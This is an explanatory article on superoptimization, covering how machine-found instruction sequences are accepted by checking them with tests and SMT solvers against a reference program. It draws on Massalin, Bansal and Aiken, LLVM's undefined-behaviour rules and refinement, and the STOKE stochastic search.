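# Superoptimization: accepting machine-found code by checking it against a simple reference program

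## What superoptimization is, and why the search need not be trusted

Superoptimization is the automatic search for a faster or shorter program that gives the same results as an existing one. A superoptimizer starts from a reference program, usually a handful of machine instructions, and tries other instruction sequences, called candidates, until it finds an equivalent one that is faster or shorter. A separate procedure, the equivalence check, decides whether a candidate may replace the reference. Bansal and Aiken, in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), repeat an old complaint that the word "superoptimization" is an oxymoron, since nothing can be better than optimal. The word exists because compiler writers already used "optimization" for improving code, which produces the best possible code only by accident.

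### Fixed rules and search

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor runs, and improves the code using rules its developers wrote. Many of these are peephole optimizations, which match a short pattern of instructions and replace it with a more efficient one. A classic rule turns multiplication by a power of two into a shift, so x × 8 becomes x with its bits moved three places to the left. Such a rule consists of a pattern, a replacement and a precondition, which in this case is that the constant is a power of two.

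Writing these rules is slow because a developer has to notice a wasteful pattern, find a better one, work out how far the replacement generalizes, and code it. LLVM, the compiler framework behind the C compiler Clang, keeps most of its peephole rules in a component with over 50,000 lines of hand-written C++, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies that the paper cites found that peephole optimizers are among the most error-prone parts of a compiler.

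A superoptimizer works from the processor's instruction set rather than from such a list of rules. A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, a small set of storage slots of fixed width. Each instruction performs one small operation, such as adding one register to another, shifting the bits of a register, comparing two values, or jumping to another place in the program. An 8-bit register can hold 256 patterns of bits, which represent 0 to 255 as unsigned numbers or −128 to 127 as signed numbers, so 253 and −3 are the same pattern. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0 because 256 does not fit in 8 bits.

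Very short programs often exploit exactly these oddities. Massalin, in *Superoptimizer* (1987), the paper that introduced the term, gives the example of the signum function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A C compiler of the time produced nine instructions for it, and a clever programmer could manage six, using comparisons and jumps. The search found four for the Motorola 68020 processor, with no jumps at all:

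```
add.l  d0, d0    double d0 (the input x); its sign bit moves into the carry flag
subx.l d1, d1    d1 becomes d1 − d1 − carry
negx.l d0        d0 becomes 0 − d0 − carry; carry is now 1 exactly if x was not 0
addx.l d1, d1    d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry
```

Here d0 and d1 are registers, and the carry flag is a single bit that catches what overflows from an addition or subtraction.

| Input x | d1 after the second line | Carry after the third line | Final d1 |
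|---|---|---|---|
| negative | −1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| positive | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The code is correct, but few people would see that at a glance, and nothing in it resembles the original. Anyone who wants to use code like this needs a better reason to accept it than that it looks plausible.

### One rewrite, checked two ways

Take an unsigned 8-bit number x. The reference program shifts x right by 3 places and tests whether the result equals 0. The candidate tests whether x is less than 8, which saves the shift. (LLVM has a fixed rule of the same family: in one of its 8-bit tests, "the upper six bits are all zero" becomes "less than 4".)

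The simplest check is to try every input. Shifting right by 3 divides by 8 and discards the remainder. For x from 0 to 7, the quotient is 0, and both the reference and the candidate give "true". For x from 8 to 255, the quotient is between 1 and 31, and both give "false". This covers all 256 inputs, so it proves that the candidate matches the reference.

The other way uses an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical formula about, for example, fixed-width integers and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. PyPy's *Finding Simple Rewrite Rules for the JIT with Z3* (2024), a tutorial from the developers of a fast Python implementation, explains how to get a proof out of such a tool: to establish a statement for every x, ask for an x that makes it false. For the shift example the question is whether any x exists with

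(x >> 3 = 0) ≠ (x < 8)

where both the shift and the comparison treat x as unsigned. In the Python interface to the solver Z3 that is one line:

```
solver.check((z3.LShR(x, 3) == 0) != z3.ULT(x, 8))
```

The answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), meaning that no such x exists and the two programs agree on every input. The left side holds exactly when the five upper bits of x are all zero, because the shift discards the other three. The right side holds under the same condition, because x is at least 8 if any of those five bits is 1. The formula could therefore be true only if one condition were both true and false. A solver works with relations between bits in roughly this way, so it does not have to try the inputs one at a time.

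If the candidate had been "x is less than 9", the solver would have returned "sat" and a counterexample, an input on which the candidate and the reference differ. The only such input here is x = 8, and ten random tests would miss it about 96% of the time. A signed comparison with 8 would also be wrong, on half of all inputs. For example, it treats 253 as −3, which is less than 8, but 253 shifted right by 3 is 31, not 0.

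Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as inputs get larger. A program with two 64-bit inputs has 2^128 input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) reports just under 500,000 test runs a second for the superoptimizer STOKE. At that speed, testing every value of a single 64-bit input would take over a million years, and testing every pair would take about 2 × 10^25 years. The solver's formula has only grown from 8 input bits to 128, though some formulas of that size are still too hard to solve. PyPy's script gives the solver ten seconds per question and treats a timeout as "not proved".

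### The search proposes, the check decides

Treating timeouts this way makes the check sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong candidate, though it may reject a right one or fail to decide. If a sound check accepts a candidate, the candidate is correct regardless of where it came from. "x is less than 8" is a valid replacement whether an engineer derived it, a random search produced it or an attacker supplied it.

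Bansal (2022), in *Equivalence Checking as the Backbone of Compiler Development*, draws the arrangement as a loop in which a search procedure submits a candidate and the equivalence checker either accepts it or returns a counterexample that the search can use on its next attempt. The slides list enumeration, random search, constraint solving and neural networks as possible search procedures, and leave a blank for the reader to add another. Among later superoptimizers, STOKE samples candidates at random, Souper derives rewrites for LLVM with a solver, and AlphaDev learned to write sorting routines. Bansal calls all such methods noisy and contrasts the loop with the usual way of adding optimizations to a compiler, in which experts review engineers' ideas, reject many as too complex or too specialized, and still let bugs through.

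Developers can replace the search with a stronger one without redoing any correctness argument, and nobody has to explain why the new code works. A bad search wastes computer time and may miss a speedup. If the checker can't decide whether the new code matches the reference, the old code stays in place.

The search can go untrusted only to the extent that the check can be trusted, and a hostile search requires a more reliable check than a random one. Suppose the check were only a fixed set of 18 test inputs. A random wrong program would rarely pass them all, but an adversary who knew the inputs could easily write one that was right on those 18 and wrong elsewhere. Similarly, random candidates may never trigger a flaw in a solver or in its description of the processor, but a search that is rewarded for triggering the flaw will tend to find it.

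The check's description of the instructions is also easy to get slightly wrong. PyPy's tutorial deliberately starts with a version that leaves out the conditions under which each operation has a defined result, and the solver confirms that the remainder of x divided by 0 is x. That is true of the formula but meaningless for the program, and the rule disappears once the conditions are restored. The published listing also encodes the signed right shift as a left shift, apparently by accident. The rules it yields for that operation (shifting by zero changes nothing, shifting zero gives zero) are correct despite the error because they hold for shifts in both directions.

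The reference has to be right as well. If the programmer meant "x is at most 8" and wrote the shift by mistake, the check will accept a faster program with the same mistake. Acceptance also covers only the exact code that was checked, so the proof no longer applies if somebody tidies up the candidate afterwards or another tool rewrites it before it reaches the processor.

### From tests to solvers

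Massalin's program, the first superoptimizer, did not have a sound check. It generated every sequence of one instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on, and stopped at the first that matched the reference. If the matching test is correct, that first match is the shortest program. Massalin first tried an exact test, which expanded both programs into Boolean formulas over the input bits and compared them term by term. It tested about 40 programs a second, which was fast enough to find programs of up to three instructions.

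So Massalin turned to running each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs. For signum, the first were −1000, 0 and 456, which together eliminate any program that always gives the same answer, always gives answers of the same sign, or returns its own input. All the numbers from −1024 to 1024 followed. These tests raised the rate to 50,000 programs a second, and the search reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours on a 16 MHz machine, although it had only 10 to 15 kinds of instruction to choose from. Massalin then dropped the exact test, read through the survivors by hand, and reported never having found a wrong one. That is a decent record for small arithmetic programs, but the signum tests cover only 2,049 of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so correctness on the others depended on Massalin reading the code carefully.

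Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, adopted exhaustive search to find jump-free code for GCC. A person had to specify each function to search for, and the search produced a few tens of rules.

Denali, which Rajeev Joshi, Greg Nelson and Keith Randall presented in 2002, considered only candidates that were equivalent to the reference by construction. Its users supplied axioms, such as that addition is associative or that a left shift by one place multiplies by 2. Denali worked out the ways of computing the reference that followed from these axioms, and a solver picked the fastest. This search could reach much longer programs than enumeration could. But the search must then be trusted, because the axioms and the machinery that applies them have to be right. It can also find only optimizations that follow from the axioms. Bansal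 and Aiken chose enumeration instead because they did not want to rule out optimizations that they had not thought of.

Their own system, from 2006, ran tests first and then attempted a proof. It collected short instruction sequences from existing compiled programs, ran each on two pseudo-random machine states, and stored it under a hash of the outcome. Then it enumerated sequences of up to three instructions for Intel's x86 processors, about 500,000 a second, and looked for matching hashes. It treated sequences that differ only in register names as one and left out redundant instructions, which cut the number of three-instruction sequences from 162 billion to about 3 billion. The system ran each match on 18 test inputs. If the match passed, a SAT solver, which is like an SMT solver but works on true-or-false variables instead of integers, compared the final registers and memory for every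 possible input.

Bansal and Aiken found a number of pairs that passed all the tests but failed the proof, contrary to Massalin's experience. Random inputs rarely make two computed values equal or two memory addresses coincide, so a candidate that mishandles either case can look correct. Massalin's programs used only registers, which may explain part of the difference. Tests are therefore useful for rejecting candidates quickly, but passing them is not enough to accept one.

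Accepted pairs went into a table, so the slow search ran once and later uses needed only a lookup. Optimizing a whole program took less than two seconds. On small loops over arrays, the table made GCC's output 1.7 to 10 times faster, partly because the table included vector instructions that GCC did not use. On full benchmark programs, the gain was 1 to 5%.

Compiler researchers had meanwhile arrived at a similar division of labour. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argue in *Translation Validation* (1998) that proving a compiler always produces correct code tends to freeze its design, because every revision requires a new proof. They propose translation validation, which checks the output of each compiler run without relying on how the compiler produced it. An analyzer compares the source program with the output and produces either a counterexample or a proof script. A second program, simple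 enough for people to verify almost by reading it, checks the script.

Pnueli and colleagues worked with a specialized language for control systems. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to an unmodified GCC by comparing the program before and after each stage of compilation. The validator ran on the code of GCC itself and of the Linux kernel, made compilation about four times slower, and detected known bugs in an older GCC version. It also raised false alarms, in about one function in ten for some optimizations. Better engineering can reduce false alarms but not eliminate them for all programs, because program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every case. A compiler team has to investigate each false alarm, whereas a superoptimizer can drop the candidate and keep the reference program.

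## Stating what the faster code must preserve

Before running an equivalence check, someone has to decide which results must match, and on which inputs. This was obvious in the shift example, because the program had one input and one yes-or-no output. Ordinary machine code overwrites registers, sets flags and writes to memory, and most of those effects don't matter to the rest of the program. Requiring all of them to match will rule out most improvements, but requiring too little will let wrong code pass the check with a valid proof.

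### Which results count

A register or memory location is live at some point in a program if later code may read its value before overwriting it. The live outputs of a piece of code are the locations that are live when it finishes. Its live inputs are the locations whose starting values it needs. Schkufza and colleagues define equality for STOKE in terms of these two lists. Let I be the live inputs and O the live outputs of a reference program f. A candidate g equals f if the following holds for any two starting states s and t of the machine:

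if s and t agree on every location in I, then f run from s and g run from t leave the same values in every location in O.

Locations outside O may end up different. The starting states may also differ outside I, so a candidate fails if its answer depends on the initial value of a register outside I. Massalin's four-instruction signum program does not fail this way, although its second line reads d1 before anything has written to it. That line subtracts d1 from itself, so the old value cancels out.

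The same program shows how leaving a register off the list can make a wrong replacement look correct. Suppose the reference puts the sign of x in d1 and leaves x in d0. If d1 is the only live output, the four-instruction version is a correct replacement. But if the next piece of code multiplies d0 by d1 to get the absolute value of x, d0 is live too, and the four-instruction version has overwritten it, because its first line doubles d0 and its third negates the result. For x = 5, it leaves 1 in d1 and −10 in d0, so the product is −10 instead of 5.

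If the user lists only d1, a solver will prove this replacement correct for all 4.3 billion inputs. If d0 is also listed, the proof fails, because the two programs agree on d0 only when x is 0 and every other input is a counterexample. The solver cannot detect that d0 is missing from the list, because the list is part of its input.

Listing too many registers as live outputs is safe but loses optimizations. In the tutorial for *STOKE*, the user lists the input and live output registers by hand for a loop that counts the 1 bits in a 64-bit number. The input is rdi, and the only live output is rax. STOKE replaces the loop with a single instruction, which cuts the test program's running time from 1.046 to 0.133 seconds. The loop shifts the number right until rdi holds 0, whereas the instruction leaves rdi unchanged. If the user had listed rdi as a live output, the check would have rejected the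 replacement because of this difference, even though no later code reads that value.

Some live outputs are easy to forget because the function doesn't use them. By convention, when a function on an x86-64 processor returns, certain registers must hold the same values as when it was called. STOKE halts test runs of candidates that break this convention, and its solver-based validator can optionally check for it. A compiler can avoid most hand-typed lists of live outputs by scanning the code that follows to find which locations it reads, and can treat a location as live when it cannot determine whether that location is read.

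### Which inputs count

A candidate may be correct on only some inputs. The x86 bit-counting instruction has a version that looks at only the lower 32 bits of a register, and the STOKE tutorial warns that the search sometimes returns this version if no test input uses more than 32 bits. That candidate is wrong for the function as written, but a program that counts bits only in numbers below 2^32 could safely use it.

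"x is below 2^32" is a precondition, a fact that must hold of the input wherever the code runs. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, have AI agents write faster functions together with machine-checked proofs, and they describe how to handle a function specialized to one kind of input. The agent expresses the precondition as a predicate P, a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false for any input. The specialized function g then has to satisfy

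for every x, if P(x) is true, then g(x) = f(x).

Where P is false, g may return anything. To use it safely, the agent builds a guarded replacement h:

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) is true, and h(x) = f(x) otherwise.

This h equals f on every input. When P(x) is true, h returns g(x), which the proof shows is equal to f(x). Otherwise, h runs f itself. The drawback is that h must evaluate P on every call and the program must keep the old code.

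The guard for the bit counter is a single comparison, but for other functions the guard can take more time than the optimization saves. Suppose f looks for a name in a list by reading from the start, and g uses binary search, which needs about 20 steps for a million names but works only if the list is sorted. Confirming that the list is sorted takes about a million comparisons, so h would usually be slower than f.

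Ye and colleagues allow the agent to deploy g without the guard if the callers guarantee P. The proof about g stays the same, but someone must now show that P holds at every call to the function, including any call added later. This is easier when the guarantee comes from nearby code. Souper takes its preconditions from the branches the program must have followed to reach the code being optimized. AlphaDev's "swap move", which saves one instruction when sorting three numbers, is valid only because an earlier step has put two of them in order.

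### Preconditions built into the language

In C, adding two signed integers has a precondition, which is that the sum must fit in its type. If it doesn't, the C standard calls the behaviour undefined and places no requirements on any part of the program's run, including the value of the sum. The programmer therefore has to guarantee that overflow never happens, and the compiler may assume that it doesn't.

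Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM project, explains what compilers gain from undefined signed overflow in *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011). They can replace "x + 1 > x" with "true", and x × 2 / 2 with x. The bigger gains are in loops. A loop that counts i up from 0 while i ≤ N runs exactly N + 1 times if i cannot overflow. If i wraps around to a negative number, the loop never ends when N is the largest integer, and compilers that must allow for that case lose a range of loop optimizations.

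Traditional C programs often relied on signed overflow wrapping around, according to GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples*, even though C leaves it undefined. They worked until compilers began to optimize on the assumption that signed overflow never happens. Programmers who want wraparound can use unsigned integers, for which C defines it, or compile with the `-fwrapv` option in GCC or Clang, which disables those optimizations.

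LLVM IR, the intermediate language in which LLVM represents and improves programs, has to express these rules precisely. LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour distinguishes two kinds, immediate and deferred. Dividing by zero is immediate undefined behaviour, so a program that does it loses every guarantee, even for output it should have printed earlier. Overflow is deferred undefined behaviour if the addition carries the flag `nsw`, for "no signed wrap". The result is then a special value called poison, whereas an addition without the flag wraps around. Most operations on poison produce more poison, and the program's behaviour becomes undefined only if it uses poison in certain ways, such as to decide a branch.

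*Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains why compilers need deferred undefined behavior. A compiler can speed up a loop that stores x + 1 in each of n array elements by computing x + 1 once, before the loop. But if n is 0, the original program never does the addition, while the optimized program still does, and the addition overflows if x is the largest integer. If overflow were immediately undefined, this optimization would break a correct program. With deferral, the overflowing addition produces a poison value, which is harmless here because the loop never runs and so never uses it.

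If overflow produced undef, LLVM's value for an unspecified but ordinary integer, the design would be simpler, but the compiler could not correctly replace "a + b > a" with "b > 0". When a is the largest integer and b is 1, the first comparison is false whatever value the sum takes, because no integer is greater than a, but the second is true. Poison permits the replacement because it is not an integer and makes the whole comparison poison, so the compiler can choose the answer.

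### Refinement: a one-way relation

When the reference leaves some results open, a candidate must refine it rather than equal it. A candidate g refines a reference f if, for every input, every behaviour of g is one that f permits. So g must produce f's result where f permits exactly one, may narrow the choice where f permits several, and may do anything where f is undefined.

"x + 1 > x" is true for every signed 8-bit x below 127, the largest value. At 127 the addition overflows, and the result depends on whether the addition has the `nsw` flag.

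| Reference | Candidate | Reference at x = 127 | Candidate at x = 127 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 > x, with `nsw` | true | poison | true | yes |
| true | x + 1 > x, with `nsw` | true | poison | no |
| x + 1 > x, with `nsw` | x + 1 > x, wrapping | poison | false | yes |
| x + 1 > x, wrapping | true | false | true | no |

The first two rows contain the same pair of programs, but only one of them may replace the other. The last row matters to a superoptimizer that works on compiled code, such as STOKE. A processor's add instruction wraps, so the permission to answer "true" is lost when the compiler turns LLVM IR into machine instructions. Someone would have to supply "x is not 127" again as a precondition.

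Lopes and Regehr point out in *Alive2 Part 1* that refinement happens throughout ordinary compilation. C guarantees the result of adding two `int` values only when it is between −32767 and 32767. LLVM IR typically extends this guarantee to the full 32-bit range, and the processor then defines the remaining cases as wraparound. Each translation defines the result in more cases, and the reverse translation would be wrong because it would leave some of those cases undefined.

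Lopes and Regehr also give an example where the candidate looks arbitrary. The reference divides x by y, and the candidate does the same unless y is 0, when it returns 8888. Their checker, Alive2, accepts this because dividing by zero was undefined in the reference. It rejects the reverse replacement, with the counterexample y = 0. A candidate that doesn't access memory can fail in two ways: it can return a different definite answer, or it can be undefined on an input for which the reference had a definite answer.

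Plausible rewrites can fail in the second way. An example in LLVM's manual is a function that returns 3 / v if a condition c is true and 0 if it is false. A rewrite could remove the branch by dividing first and then choosing between the two results. But when c is false and v is 0, this version divides by zero, while the original returns 0.

The undef value causes stranger failures because each use of it may yield a different number. If y is undef, 2 × y is always even, but y + y can be odd, as in 1 + 0. Replacing 2 × y with y + y therefore adds possible results, which refinement forbids. Lee and colleagues reported in 2017 that LLVM was making replacements of this kind.

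*Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the language instead, by removing undef. Alive2 finds 136 incorrect optimizations in LLVM's test suite, and 25 of them would become correct if undef did not exist. LLVM's developers have removed 58% of the uses of undef in their code over five years. Most of the remaining uses come from reading uninitialized memory, and the paper proposes extensions to LLVM IR to cover that case. The incorrect optimizations suggest that even compiler developers misjudge what a replacement has to preserve, so a superoptimizer that relies on an informal reading of the rules is likely to make similar mistakes.

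### A reference program or a written specification

So far the existing program has defined what the new one must do. The alternative is to write a specification, a logical statement of which outputs are acceptable for each input, and check the candidate against it.

Ye and colleagues prefer a reference program to a specification. A specification takes work to write, and then somebody has to trust it, although even carefully curated ones contain errors. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same records as the input. A working sort routine already has that property, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The reference can also be the simplest correct algorithm, however slow, and people can run it to see what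 it does on an input they care about.

A reference program defines the required behavior completely, including any bugs, so a candidate that happens to fix a bug fails the check. This matters especially when the reference is itself a translation. Ye and colleagues had agents port 40 programs to Lean, a programming language with a proof checker, to obtain reference programs for their method. The ports passed 87.68% of the tests that the original programs passed, so proving that new code is equivalent to a port doesn't establish that the code is equivalent to the original.

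A reference also turns accidents into requirements. Suppose a program sorts three people by age: Ann, who is 30, Bob, who is 25, and Cal, who is 30. A simple insertion sort returns Bob, Ann, Cal, keeping Ann ahead of Cal because she came first in the input. A faster algorithm might return Bob, Cal, Ann. The specification above accepts both orders, while equality with the insertion sort rejects the second. (The problem doesn't arise when sorting plain integers, because nobody can tell two equal integers apart.)

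Whether the rejection is a loss depends on the callers. A caller that sorts by name and then sorts the result by age relies on people of the same age staying in alphabetical order, and the author of the sort routine may not know that such a caller exists. Exact equality is therefore the better default for code already in use. It may preserve an accidental requirement and so give up some speed, but that is better than accepting a broken program because the specification left out a real requirement.

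Ye and colleagues also discuss an intermediate option, keeping the reference but requiring only that f(x) and g(x) satisfy a chosen relation, such as containing the same records in an acceptable order. They warn that a loose relation can allow incorrect code to pass, as a weak specification can, and that the choice should depend on what callers can observe. A developer can inspect every call to a sort used in one program and decide whether ties matter, but nobody can do this for a sort in a public library.

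Requiring the faster code to return the same results as the reference program does not limit its running time or size, and it permits timing leaks. For example, a password check that stops at the first wrong character gives the same answers as one that always reads every character, but someone could learn from its running time how much of a guess was right. For decimal fractions, requiring equal results can be stricter than callers need, because rounding may change the last digit when the same numbers are added in a different order.

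## Random search filtered by tests and confirmed by a solver: STOKE

STOKE optimizes loop-free machine code for 64-bit x86 processors. Its best-known result is 11 instructions long, which is far too long to find by enumeration. These processors have nearly 400 operations, so there are about 4 × 10^28 possible sequences of 11, not counting the choice of registers and constants. Massalin reached 12 instructions by allowing only 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, and Bansal and Aiken stopped at sequences of three.

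Schkufza and colleagues therefore chose not to try every program. STOKE makes a random edit to a single candidate program, keeps or undoes the edit depending on a numerical score, and repeats this millions of times. It can miss a faster program, so a failed run doesn't show that none exists. Because nearly every program along the way is wrong, much of STOKE's design concerns how to score wrong programs.

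### Grading a wrong program

The cost of a candidate R has two parts, and lower is better:

c(R) = eq(R) + perf(R)

The term perf(R) estimates speed by adding up the average latencies of R's instructions (the time each takes to deliver its result) and subtracting the same sum for the reference. Measuring the actual running time after every edit would take too long, so STOKE times only the best few candidates at the end.

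The term eq(R) measures how wrong the candidate is. STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the bits in its live outputs that differ from the reference's. It then adds 1 for each access to memory that the reference did not use, 1 for each floating-point exception, and 2 for each read of a register or memory location with no defined value. STOKE runs candidates in a sandbox, so a forbidden memory read yields 0 instead of crashing the search.

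One of the paper's benchmarks turns off the lowest 1 bit of a number, so 12 (1100 in binary) becomes 8 (1000). A short solution subtracts 1 and then applies a bitwise AND with the original number, which keeps only the bits that are 1 in both. On three 4-bit inputs, the steps towards that solution score as follows:

| Input x | Correct result | x unchanged | x − 1 | (x − 1) AND x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
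| 0110 | 0100 | 0110 (1 wrong bit) | 0101 (1 wrong bit) | 0100 (none) |
| 1000 | 0000 | 1000 (1 wrong bit) | 0111 (3 wrong bits) | 0000 (none) |
| 1100 | 1000 | 1100 (1 wrong bit) | 1011 (2 wrong bits) | 1000 (none) |
| Total | | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail score would be the same for "x unchanged" and "x − 1", since both get every input wrong. Counting wrong bits separates them, but the ranking is misleading here because "x − 1" scores worse than "x unchanged" even though it is one instruction away from the solution. A search that accepted only improvements could stay at "x unchanged" forever.

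Counting wrong bits also gives too little credit for a right answer in the wrong place. Suppose a 4-bit register, al, should end up holding 1111, and a candidate leaves 0000 there but 1111 in another register, dl. All four bits of al are wrong, so the candidate scores 4, the worst possible, although one more instruction could copy the answer across. STOKE compares the wanted value with every register of the same width. The score is the number of wrong bits in the closest match, plus a fixed penalty if that match is in the wrong register. With a penalty of 1, as in the paper's illustration, the score drops from 4 to 1. The experiments used a penalty of 3.

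On the paper's main example, the search with the relaxed rule reached zero cost, while in the same time the search with the strict rule did only slightly better than picking programs at random. Schkufza and colleagues attribute this to a kind of parallel search, in which a candidate can build several partial results in different registers and is scored on whichever comes closest.

### Random edits and the acceptance rule

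A candidate has 50 slots, each of which holds an instruction or stays empty. STOKE chooses among four kinds of edit:

- replace an instruction's operation with another that takes the same kinds of operands;
- replace one operand, such as a register or a constant;
- swap two instructions;
- replace a whole instruction with a random one, or empty its slot.

Operand edits make up half the total, and the other three kinds about a sixth each. If an edit lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged, STOKE keeps it. If the edit raises the cost, STOKE may still keep it. The probability of moving from R to an edited version R* is

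min(1, exp(−β × (c(R*) − c(R))))

where β is a constant that sets how strongly the search resists getting worse. The experiments used β = 0.1.

| Rise in cost | Chance of keeping the edit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 74% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 32 (one more wrong bit in each test) | 4% |
| 100 | about 1 in 22,000 |

In the example above, the step from "x unchanged" to "x − 1" raises the cost by 3, so the search accepts it about three times in four. A later edit can add the AND.

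The rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to compute in full. Give every program the probability

p(R) = exp(−β × c(R)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z, because that would mean scoring every program. But the acceptance rule needs only the ratio p(R*) / p(R), in which Z cancels and leaves the exponential above. A search that ran forever would visit each program in proportion to its probability, and so the cheapest ones most often. A real run ends long before that, and works in practice like a hill climb that can back out of dead ends. (The paper's preprint prints the exponent once as a ratio of the two costs, and the latency term with its sign reversed. The forms given here follow from its definitions.)

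The simple ratio is exact only if each edit is as likely as the edit that undoes it. Schkufza and colleagues argue that this holds for all four kinds of edit, but deletion looks like an exception. An edit to a whole instruction empties the slot about one time in six, but the chance of later refilling it with the same instruction is tiny, because there are hundreds of operations and many operands to draw from. The search therefore favours short programs somewhat more than the formula implies, which affects only which candidates it finds.

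The rule also lets STOKE skip tests. STOKE draws its random number p before running any tests, and keeps an edit only if it raises the cost by less than −ln(p) / β, which is 6.9 for p = 0.5. Once the edited program's accumulated cost exceeds the current program's cost by more than this limit, STOKE can abandon the remaining tests, because the edit is certain to be rejected. On the main example, this almost tripled the number of edits it could try, to more than 50,000 a second at the peak.

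### Why the solver stays out of the inner loop

STOKE could have used an exact equivalence check for eq(R), scoring equivalent programs 0 and all others 1, but this would have been much slower than running tests. On the paper's benchmarks, the solver completed well under 100 checks a second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs. Even if every candidate ran on all 32 tests, STOKE could grade about 15,000 candidates a second.

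Even with faster software, tests still run far more quickly than solver checks. *Stochastic program optimization*, a blog summary of a 2016 update to the paper, reports between 1 and 10 million test runs a second but fewer than 1,000 solver checks.

Besides being slow, a solver gives every wrong program the same score. A search that relied on this score could not distinguish a nearly correct program from a completely wrong one, so it would find a correct program only by chance.

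STOKE therefore runs the tests first. If a candidate fails any of them, its score is the amount of error, and STOKE skips the solver. If the candidate passes every test, the solver compares it with the reference on all inputs. The candidate scores 0 if the solver proves the two equivalent and 1 if it finds a counterexample, which STOKE adds to the tests.

A candidate that uses the 32-bit version of the bit-counting instruction passes if every test input is below 2^32. The solver might return 2^32 as a counterexample, because the reference counts one 1 bit in it and the candidate counts none. Once that number is among the tests, the search can reject the same mistake in a fraction of a millisecond if it recurs. Each new test also changes the cost function in the middle of the search. Schkufza and colleagues found that after only a few failed proofs, the tests predicted the solver's answer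 well.

One of the examples distributed with *STOKE* uses no prepared tests. It computes parity (whether a number has an odd or even count of 1 bits), and the solver's counterexamples provide all the inputs that guide the search.

The tutorial omits the solver. It guides the search with 8 tests and accepts a result that also passes 1,016 others. The extra tests catch candidates that pass the first 8 by luck, but they aren't a sound check. Users can switch to the solver-based validator with an option, though according to the tutorial, a full proof for its bit counter takes a while.

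### Two searches with different starting points

An early version of STOKE started from LLVM's unoptimized output and regularly turned it into the equivalent of what GCC produces at `-O3`, the usual setting for fast code. It rarely matched code written by experts.

Unoptimized and optimized compiler output mostly follow the same algorithm, and a chain of small improvements leads from one to the other. Expert code may follow a different algorithm. To reach it by single edits, the search would have to build the new code in spare slots beside the old code, and it would be penalized for the extra instructions until it deleted the old code at the end. The acceptance rule permits every step of that path, but the chance of completing it in a reasonable time is negligible.

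Schkufza and colleagues split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and looks only for a correct program, regardless of speed. That program may have nothing in common with the reference. The optimization phase starts from the reference and from each program that synthesis found, and uses the full cost function, which includes speed. Each phase had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core processors. STOKE then timed the candidates whose cost was within 20% of the lowest and returned the fastest.

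During optimization, the search may pass through incorrect programs on its way to a faster correct one. Because the cost is a sum, a fast program with a few wrong bits can score better than a correct one. In a progress report in the *STOKE* tutorial, the lowest-cost candidate so far has a cost of 9 and is wrong, while the lowest-cost correct candidate has a cost of 15. A low total is therefore not evidence of correctness, so STOKE has to keep a separate record of the best candidate that passed the check.

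The main success of the two-phase search was a piece of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. This routine, the Montgomery multiplication kernel, multiplies a 64-bit number by another that arrives in two 32-bit halves, and then adds two further 64-bit numbers to the 128-bit product. LLVM's unoptimized version had 116 lines. STOKE reduced it to the following, where the last register named on each line receives the result:

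```
shlq 32, rcx     shift the upper half into position
mov  edx, edx    clear the top 32 bits of rdx, which holds the lower half
xorq rdx, rcx    join the two halves in rcx
movq rcx, rax    copy the joined number to rax
mulq rsi         multiply by rsi; rdx gets the top 64 bits, rax the bottom 64
addq r8, rdi     add the two further numbers to each other
adcq 0, rdx      pass any carry up to rdx
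addq rdi, rax    add their sum to the bottom half of the product
adcq 0, rdx      pass any carry up to rdx
movq rdx, r8     deliver the top half
movq rax, rdi    deliver the bottom half
```

GCC's version is 16 lines longer because it does four smaller multiplications and adds the results, as people do with two-digit numbers on paper. STOKE's version uses the processor's single instruction for a full 128-bit product. STOKE's version ran 1.6 times faster than GCC's and slightly faster than OpenSSL's handwritten assembly. Its second line copies a register to itself to clear the upper 32 bits, because these processors set those bits to zero whenever the lower 32 are written.

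No series of short local replacements can turn GCC's version into this one, so a table of small rewrites like Bansal and Aiken's could not have produced it.

### How the validator works, and an unexplained proof

STOKE's validator translates the reference and the candidate into formulas over bit vectors, which are fixed-length rows of bits. Each register becomes a vector of 8 to 128 bits. Each instruction becomes a constraint that relates the machine's state before it to the state after it, and together these constraints describe the final state. The validator requires both programs to start with the same live inputs, then uses a solver named STP to check whether any starting state leads to different live outputs.

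Memory needs an extra rule, because two instructions may compute the same address in different ways. For every pair of memory accesses, the validator adds the constraint

if address 1 = address 2, then value 1 = value 2.

The number of these constraints grows with the square of the number of memory accesses, and unoptimized code accesses memory constantly because it stores its variables on the stack. To keep the formulas manageable, the validator assumes that programs refer to the stack only at fixed distances from the stack pointer. It can then treat each stack location as a named variable.

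STP failed to finish on formulas with two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, and some benchmarks had four. The validator therefore replaces each of these operations with an uninterpreted function, whose only defined property is that equal inputs give equal outputs.

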